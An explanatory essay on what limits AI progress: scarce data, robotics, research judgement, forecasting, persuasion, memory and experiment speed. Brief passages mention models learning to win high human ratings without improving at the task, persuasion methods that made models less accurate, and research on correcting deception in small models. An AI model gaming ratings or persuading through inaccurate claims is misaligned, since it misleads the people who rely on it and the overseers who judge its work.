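The researchers got a lower loss with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. They trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, changing only its order and the random numbers each model started with. A single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns, and models trained separately often learn different ones. Three models together had a loss below the limit of 3.43. The estimated loss with an unlimited number of models was 3.34, and better training settings reduced it to 3.27.

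Combining larger models with larger ensembles lowered the limit again. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that result, even with infinite compute. With these methods, compute can therefore replace some of the data, but not all of it. If the demand for text doubles every year, needing a fifth as much postpones the shortage by a little over two years.

The finished model needn't take much computing power to run. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The data savings were also larger in a narrower subject. When the researchers continued training an existing model on mathematical text, an ensemble using 4 billion tokens did better than the default method using all 73 billion.

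These limits are extrapolations from four model sizes and ensembles of up to five models. The dataset had only 200 million tokens, or about 160 million words, which is somewhat more than a 13-year-old has heard. Yet a loss of 3.27 is equivalent to guessing the next token from 26 equally likely options. Ensembles and weight decay therefore don't come close to explaining how children learn so much from so few words.

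Researchers have since improved on the method. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also uses ensembles, and its new recipe gives a loss more than 0.15 lower than following earlier advice for training on limited data. *q0* (2026) uses snapshots from a single training run instead of separately trained models.

But *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best possible result can require a very large number of training steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. Buying more chips doesn't remove that wait, so a developer with a deadline is limited by time as well as by the total number of operations. These experiments used at most 3 billion tokens and 1.5 billion parameters.

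Another way to use compute is to have a model paraphrase the text. Training on paraphrases may help a network learn the facts instead of the exact sentences. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula for deciding when to switch from rereading the text to paraphrasing it.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), synthetic text made from real documents lowered the limit for ensembles by at least another 0.12. Text that a model wrote without a source document improved a single model but did not lower the limit for an ensemble. This suggests that the source matters. More compute can't give a paraphrase a fact that is missing from both the original text and the model rewriting it.

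### Which abilities have a source of correction?

All these methods need a reliable source of correction that is easy to use. More compute allows more attempts, but something outside the model has to show which were good. Such a source exists for some abilities but not for others.

| Ability | What corrects mistakes | How far compute can replace human data |
|---|---|---|
| Playing board games | The rules | Almost completely |
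| Proving formal statements | A proof checker | Mostly, but people still choose many of the problems |
| Writing programs | Tests | Largely, where the tests are thorough |
| Predicting ordinary text | The real next word | By several times in small experiments |
| Knowing facts | A record or an observation | Hardly at all if nobody has recorded the fact |
| Managing a company | Results, often years later | Very little |

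The table roughly matches where AI has improved fastest, although these are also the fields where developers have tried hardest. It also explains why language models could learn so much from text without any special check. The model predicts each next word, and its prediction can be corrected against the word that actually follows. The supply of these corrections is limited by the amount of text.

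Some abilities don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. Robots can practise in simulation, but how much this helps depends on how closely the simulation matches the real world. People often disagree about whether an essay is persuasive or a research idea is promising, so a model trained on their judgments may learn to produce work they rate highly instead of getting better at the task.

### Would a data shortage slow self-improving AI?

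Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, told Transformer that a lack of data will keep AI from improving itself as fast as some forecasts assume. These forecasts expect AI to design better AI within months of becoming able to do AI research, with little need for new human data. But AI research requires skills such as choosing good experiments, running huge computing clusters and making chips, and much of what people know about these has never been written down. Reed thinks AI that learns more from each example won't solve this, because the necessary examples don't exist.

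He gave the chipmaker TSMC as an example. Even if every employee wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he expects it would take months to collect enough recordings. The first attempt to train on them would then fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use such data. He thinks delays like these could add several years.

Peter McIntyre's experience supports part of this argument. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and reward. One project needed experts at attacking AI systems to design the tasks, and he said the supply of such experts is limited. He warned that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop."

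Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects the data shortage to be temporary. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI uses, which proves that far better learning methods are possible. He thinks automated researchers could develop such a method mostly in digital environments, where practice takes few resources. If it worked in law, medicine and games, it would probably work elsewhere with little human data. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects them to spend as much as they need to.

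Events in 2026 support Davidson's view of how fast learning methods can improve. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 81% in nine months in the standard setup, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki thinks many basic advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. But the ARC games have fixed rules, clear goals and immediate feedback on every action, so they can't show how quickly AI would learn a job whose results take months to appear.

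Reed's argument is strongest where the missing knowledge can't be worked out from anything already recorded. But new engineers at TSMC face the same problem, and they learn by doing the job and asking colleagues. An AI system that needed as few examples as they do could learn the same way and pass on what it learned to every copy of itself. It would still have to wait months for the factory to finish each batch of chips, however fast the AI runs.

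## Does acting in the physical world need more than computing power?

In 1988 Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, still holds for robots. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine leading AI models control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse perfectly, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack.

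### Moravec's explanation

Moravec thought the paradox came mostly from the amount of computation each ability needs. His 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles* (organism.earth) compares conscious reasoning to ripples on a deep pool. A clerk adding up figures handles a few digits at a time, while the eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. The brain interprets these data by testing huge numbers of guesses, such as whether there is an edge at each point of an image. Arithmetic uses very little of the brain's machinery, and the clerk has to work hard to ignore the rest. A mechanical calculator needs only a few cogwheels because it does nothing but arithmetic.

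If this is right, early robots failed at everyday tasks because computers were too slow, and early reasoning programs succeeded because they needed little computation. That would strongly support the claim that different kinds of intelligence are limited mainly by processing power.

But by Moravec's figures, speed now looks like an incomplete explanation. His estimate for the whole brain was 100 trillion calculations a second, and a single Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, can do nearly ten times as many of the simple operations that neural networks use. Either his estimate was far too low, which he said was possible if a program had to imitate individual neurons, or robots lacked something besides speed.

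He also expected reasoning programs to lack verbal common sense for decades, and thought that robots would develop perception first and reasoning last, but language models did the reverse. One likely reason is that people have written down trillions of words of reasoning and advice, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press on a plate. The modern form of the paradox may therefore be due as much to a lack of data as to a lack of computing power.

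### Does intelligence need a body?

In his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers had gone wrong by giving programs a tidy description of the world to reason about. A robot in constant contact with its surroundings can do without a detailed description because it can look again. He wrote that "the world is its own best model." Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground using many simple reflexes and very little computing power.

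This view is called embodiment. Its strong version is that nothing can be intelligent without a body, while its weak version is only that physical skill needs physical experience.

The strong version, that intelligence requires a body, now looks wrong. Language models have no bodies, yet they write complicated programs and solve open problems in mathematics. They may depend on the experience of the people who wrote their training text, but if so, writing can pass that experience on, and the learner doesn't need a body of its own. There is also some evidence from children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles. In 2002 Arnold von Gontard and colleagues found that these children did about as well on intelligence tests as healthy children.

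An experiment on kittens supports the weak version. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark for all but a few hours a day. During those hours, one kitten walked around inside a striped drum, pulling the other along in a small basket. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten learned to put out its paws when it came near a surface. The carried kittens caught up after about two days of running around in the light. They had evidently lacked experience of how their own movements changed what they saw.

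A simulation can sometimes provide that experience. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues ran thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The resulting controller worked on a real robot, so computation had replaced almost all the physical practice needed to learn to walk.

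Running has also improved quickly. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August 2026. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said picking up a Coke can is still very difficult. A running robot mostly touches the floor, which is easy to simulate, while a hand touches objects that slip, bend and catch on each other. Simulating these objects requires the right friction, weights and points of contact. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, getting those details right becomes harder as developers add more tasks.

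### The robot data gap

Where simulation falls short, robots have to learn from recordings of real movements. In August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called this a 100,000-year data gap, because robots had nothing comparable to learn from. At 240 words a minute without a break, reading the 12 trillion words used to train Llama 3 would take about 95,000 years.

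Companies have begun to fill the gap. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that Maniformer, a Chinese firm founded in February 2026, has collected more than a million hours of real-world data. A million hours is about 114 years, and Goldberg's target is about 830 times that. Maniformer pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework they do with its grippers. At that rate, 830 million hours would cost about $10 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford.

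Hours may be a poor measure of training data, however. A robot's cameras record far more in an hour than a reader takes in, but a thousand hours in one kitchen may teach a robot little about other kitchens. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues studied this in 2024 by collecting over 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks, such as pouring water and arranging a computer mouse, and running more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in new places with new objects followed roughly a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Once there were enough demonstrations for each place and object, adding more hardly helped. Four people could gather data from enough places in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks.

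Lin's team also found that enlarging the part of the network that interprets images improved the results, while enlarging the part that generates movements did not. More compute helped the robot see but did little to help it control its movements, at least with that amount of data.

Robotics companies have also reported large gains from data. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its π0.5 model, after training in about 100 homes and other places, did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. The same year, Generalist reported that its models' errors fell along a power law as it added data from a 270,000-hour collection. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the humanoid maker Figure found that its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without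 Figure's recordings of human behaviour. All these results come from the companies themselves, and Figure's extra training presumably used more compute as well as more data.

Critics of Goldberg's estimate can also reply that a robot needn't learn everything from robot data. If a general model has already learned from text and pictures what a dishwasher is and how to stack plates, the robot data only have to teach the remaining physical skill. A test in September 2026 gave some idea of how much of that skill remains to be learned.

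### GPT-6 Astra and RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, divided into five groups. It supplies 100 demonstrations for each of 34 training tasks but none for the Open group, because that group tests whether a robot can follow instructions it has never seen. A model attempts every task 50 times, and its final result is the average of its results on the five groups.

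Most entries are vision-language-action models, which are language models that can interpret images and have been further trained on robot demonstrations to produce movements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model that had not been trained specifically for the robot. At each turn Astra received pictures from three cameras and the positions of both arms, then chose where each gripper should go. Ordinary software worked out how to bend the joints to get there.

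Astra came first, ahead of all 40 specialised models. The table compares its success rates with those of the next two.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (changed surroundings) | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long-horizon (many steps) | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Open (new instructions) | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
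| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra did best on tasks that required general knowledge. It succeeded in 60% of attempts to arrange number tiles into the largest possible number, while no specialised model reached 5%. But it never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. In a task based on the game mah-jong, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the move, while GalaxeaVLA succeeded 90% of the time.

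The ranking therefore depends on the mix of tasks, as Understanding Robots pointed out. Without the Open group, DM0.5 would have led 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialised models did not. RoboDojo's organisers have since given systems like Astra a separate leaderboard.

The result still shows that general ability can carry over to robots. OpenAI had presented Astra mainly as a model for using computers and hardly mentioned robots, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. With the same software, the earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports a 92.1% success rate for Astra on a separate test of tasks that need memory. The best specialised model on its leaderboard reached 60.8%,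 or 75.5% with nine times more training data. Better general models can apparently replace some robot data, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's improvement came from compute.

Examples lowered Astra's success rate. When Zhang and colleagues showed it a successful attempt at the same task, the rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, and with a written account of the movements it fell to 12.9%. One possible reason is that Astra usually interpreted the task correctly without examples but failed to carry it out. The researchers also tested Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

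Two months later, a follow-up paper, *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), showed that much of the weakness had come from the surrounding software. With the same model, the average score rose from 29.7 to 50.3 on a smaller set of attempts at all 42 tasks. These scores give partial credit, so they are higher than success rates. The precision score rose from 12.7 to 29.1, compared with 24.8 for DM0.5 in the original test.

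Astra's precision improved most when each movement was stopped after at most 0.8 seconds so that it could look again, much as Brooks would have recommended. Distance estimates also helped, reducing the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16. More reasoning before each movement helped less. The average score rose from 33.3 at low reasoning effort to 38.0 at medium, then fell to 37.4 at high.

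But the better software also used more computation. An attempt cost $3.76 with an early version and $12.53 with the final one, partly because Astra could make more decisions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that Astra's success rate on RoboLab, another set of simulated tasks, rose from 57.1% to 69.2% with ten times the usual budget. Extra compute improves physical performance, but it helps most when the robot uses it to check its surroundings more often.

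OpenAI acted on these results in 2026 by closing its separate robotics team and moving the researchers into its general research and applied groups, as unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports. The company had expected to build robots on video models, then found that its general models could control robots directly. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who also runs a robotics company, pointed out that robotics firms have experience from robots working in factories, which AI laboratories may lack.

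### Driverless cars

Goldberg's own answer to the data gap was similar. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then learning from the data they collect on the job. One of his examples was Waymo, which grew out of a project Google started in 2009.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Fortune reported in November that, by the company's own analysis, they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Driving is an easier physical problem than housework in one respect, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things and so doesn't need the control of contact that robot hands lack.

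Computing power matters for driving. In 2025, Waymo researchers trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how nearby vehicles and people would move and to plan the car's own path. The error fell along a power law as training compute grew, as it does in language models. But to make the best use of extra compute, they had to increase the driving data along with the size of the model.

Rare situations are harder to learn than common ones. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the United States.

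Even 270 million miles of driving include few examples of the rarest events. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million, which is too few to compare death rates reliably. A simulator can easily produce unusual situations, but engineers first have to think of them and know how people would behave in them. Almost any language model could explain what a row of patrol cars across a freeway means, so a larger general model in the car might have helped, but running it quickly enough would be a problem of computing power.

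### Which physical limits are limits on compute?

Reaction time is the clearest case of computing power limiting physical action. In a test by Nvidia, Astra took an average of 18.6 seconds to produce each response, according to unwire.hk. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 250 metres in that time. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Physical Intelligence's π0 takes only 0.073 seconds to plan the next second of movement, but that π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, while outsiders estimate that Astra has trillions. It adds that Astra is far too large to run on a robot. Faster chips and memory would shorten Astra's response time.

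Better software can also shorten the time a robot takes to complete a task. Robocurve, which tests robots independently, let Astra send several commands at once instead of waiting for a new response after each. The median time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, the success rate rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the cost of each attempt fell from $164 to $13.

A robot's battery also limits its compute, because each operation uses energy. Figure's newest humanoid has a battery of about 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Eight H100 chips, which a very large model might need, can draw 5.6 kilowatts, so they would empty the battery in about 25 minutes even if the robot stood still. A human brain runs on about 25 watts. A robot can use chips in a data centre instead, but it then needs a small on-board model in case the connection fails.

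Touch requires sensors as well as computing power, because computation can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. Brooks argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that robots trained on videos would not learn to use their hands well. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and nobody has collected touch data on the scale of recorded speech and pictures. He described a woman who took about four times as long to light a match after researchers numbed her fingertips.

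Cameras and more training data can sometimes make up for missing touch. The designer of a test for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had expected a robot to need force sensors to put a key in a lock. Physical Intelligence's robots did it without them after training on more demonstrations, though they may still be slower or less reliable than robots that can feel the key.

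Motors and joints limit robots in ways that have little to do with computing power. Figure's earlier robot carried more than 90,000 parts in a BMW factory, but its forearms were crowded with motors and cables and repeatedly had problems with heat and reliability, according to ZDNet Korea's *BMW 3만 대 생산한 로봇 은퇴…‘피규어02’가 남긴 기록*. The finger motors of a humanoid that Astra controlled in a Stanford experiment also overheated. The best robot hands cost $50,000 each. One roboticist told ChinaTalk that a complete robot brain would be only about 20% of what robots need to make a real difference to the world.

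Remote control is a good way to test whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its software. In 2024 Tesla's humanoids served drinks at a party, apparently with people operating them from a distance, so their hardware was good enough for the job but their software wasn't. People also recorded many of RoboDojo's demonstrations by controlling its simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment, so those arms can do the tasks that current models fail. This test can't show whether the models need more compute, more data or a better method, because a human operator has a lifetime of physical experience as well as a brain.

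## What limits research judgement, persuasion, memory and experimental science?

AI does some kinds of desk work much better than others, even though none of it needs hands or touch sensors. OpenAI's researchers give much of their daily work to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The table shows success by type of work. Its figures for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian summary of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

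| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

A general shortage of compute doesn't easily explain this range, because researchers can use the same models for all five tasks. The difficulty of checking results doesn't easily explain it either, since tests can check code. But the tasks in the table differ in length. Looking in on a training run may take minutes, while writing new code for a large system may take days. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved.

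In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used similar data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and a clear result, which are less common in everyday research.

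People still supply most of the research ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with an agent, and one said the agent had found key insights. Some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

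### Can a model recognise a good research idea?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure this ability. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the final test, a model has to pick the proposal that a researcher preferred from each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

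The labels are less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, and to 77% when they also required the scores to differ by at least two points. The researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers could therefore get a low score.

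The sample is also very small, at 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would score about 60% on average. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But these results use the same few proposals, and none of the other four models in this comparison improved in both setups.

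Some of the errors look easy to fix. Each proposal answers a question, such as how to find attacks that existing tests miss. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to worry much about how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often ignored them. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

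Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents. Research judgement therefore doesn't seem to have improved automatically with other abilities. A firmer conclusion would need a bigger test, because reliably detecting a five-point difference between two models can take more than a thousand pairs. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals with peer reviewers' scores, but those scores measure whether a method is sound, not whether an idea is promising.

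Poor judgement matters less when experiments are quick and need little compute. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that look for ways to correct faults such as deception in small models. An agent proposes a method, trains a model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, checks the result against a benchmark, and tries again. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because each attempt used so little compute, the agents could test many bad ideas, and compute replaced some of the judgement. This approach doesn't work for a researcher planning a single three-month training run.

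### Forecasting caught up

Predicting world events also seems to require judgement, and until recently AI was clearly worse at it than skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The questions are about such things as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For each question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

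where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. A score of −20 is what the bots would get if they had given that outcome a 50% chance and the professionals had given it 61%.

The bots averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, so they seemed to be falling further behind the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they then scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer. The summer difference is equivalent to 50% against 50.1%, far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

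More computation was part of the reason. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other bots at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. But adding more bots to a team didn't help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals.

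Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week's research in half an hour, so it can look up how often similar events have happened instead of relying on a feel for the subject. For example, one bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question. The essay's author works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, but the explanation is plausible. If it's right, processing power can replace some of what looks like wisdom.

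Bots can also practise on past events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers can show a bot only the news from before an event, ask for a prediction and check it immediately. They can then change the bot's instructions and ask the same question again. A person who remembers the result can't do this. The article mainly credits larger language models, but also techniques like this one and data that other models can't get.

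There is still some dispute about whether AI forecasts as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells such people's forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI has not matched them in its work for clients, though it admits that its sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. Predictions about the next ten years could be much harder to improve, because bots have far fewer past cases to practise on.

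### What makes AI persuasive?

AI has gone further in persuasion, and large experiments partly explain why. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Ten times the training compute was associated with an additional shift in these ratings of only about 1.6 points.

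Other changes had larger effects. Training models for persuasion after pretraining made them up to 51% more persuasive. One method used earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The first model then wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model could be as persuasive as GPT-4o. Changing only the instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, and the best instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by about 3.5 points, more than twice the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

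So model size was not the main limit on persuasion in 2025. However, some of the gain from post-training required extra inference compute, because it came from writing several replies and choosing one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who shifted them by 8.3 points. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, even though they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

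The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' own length and speed. Normally, the AI began replying almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points, and the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted most of the difference in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

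This is a clear case of speed limiting a mental skill, but the human was the slower party. More speed may not help the AI much, because persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points, and adding another four would take roughly 114 claims. In a typical 14-minute conversation, that is one every seven seconds, which is faster than most people could take them in.

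The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, usually about ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The experiments involved written conversations between strangers, so they can't show how AI would compare with a friend or with a salesperson in the room.

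### Why is remembering a separate problem?

Most language models stop learning when their training ends. A model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, because the text is still in its context window, but its parameters don't change. It is a little like a person with a badly damaged hippocampus, who can follow a conversation but struggles to remember it later.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities to divide this into ten equally weighted parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. The mathematics score rose from 4 out of 10 to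 10 out of 10, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

The equal weights are arbitrary, so the totals don't mean much. The zero is more informative, because two years of more compute and better methods had changed almost everything else. A larger model trained in the same way still stops learning when its training ends.

One way around the problem is to keep all of a model's experience in its input. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning, but those games are short. Someone who listens to speech for a working year hears about 18 million words, or 22 million tokens. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores about a third of a megabyte of intermediate results for each token it can look back at, so a year of speech would fill the memory of more than 90 H100 chips. Developers can compress these results, or have the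 model keep notes and search them. The model then has to guess what will matter later, and notes are a poor way to store a skill.

The other way is to keep training the model, which would take very little compute. Training the same Llama model on a year's 22 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that in less than seven hours. Companies could already afford this for each user, which suggests that compute isn't the main obstacle to a model that learns each user's job.

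When a neural network learns new things, it loses some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The network stores each fact across many parameters, and each parameter helps to store many facts. Training only on this week's meetings changes those parameters to suit the meetings, and nothing protects the model's knowledge of French or chemistry. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this loss in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. They then used a network with a large table of memory slots, and updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. This model learned as many new facts, but its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

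The 2025 paper *Nested Learning*, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, describes a network in which some parts change faster than others, so that recent experience doesn't immediately overwrite older knowledge. Both projects used models with little more than a billion parameters. Neither solves the problem of deciding what is worth learning. If an agent draws the wrong lesson from a failed task, it and all its copies may repeat the mistake for months.

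### How long does an experiment take?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic than most about what AI can do for science, but he also gave one of the clearest accounts of what could hold it back. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrowed from economics the idea of asking how much more intelligence adds to a task when everything else stays the same. He named five things that can limit the gain:

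- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow no faster because a scientist is clever.
- Some questions lack data. Physicists can't choose between two theories if no instrument can detect the difference.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, even for a very powerful computer.
- People impose limits, such as laws, rules for clinical trials, and their own reluctance to change habits.
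- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Biology shows most clearly how the speed of experiments limits research. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four spent on design and analysis and six on waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six years, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut the waiting to less than a year.

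Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence, so a more intelligent designer could have saved at most two days. Making and testing the vaccine took up nearly all of the eleven months before American regulators authorised it on 18 December, and this was exceptionally fast.

AI can shorten the wait by predicting which candidates will fail, so that scientists test fewer of them. Scientists can also shorten it by running more experiments at once or enrolling more volunteers. Moderna's main trial had 30,000 people. A trial twice as large would have recorded enough infections sooner, but it would still have taken five years to show whether protection lasts that long.

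Doctors can also measure something that changes quickly instead of waiting for the result they care about, but this is risky. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death. A large American trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 7.7% of the patients who took them died, compared with 3.0% of those who took the placebo. Doctors could not have been sure that the drugs increased deaths without waiting to see how many patients died in each group.

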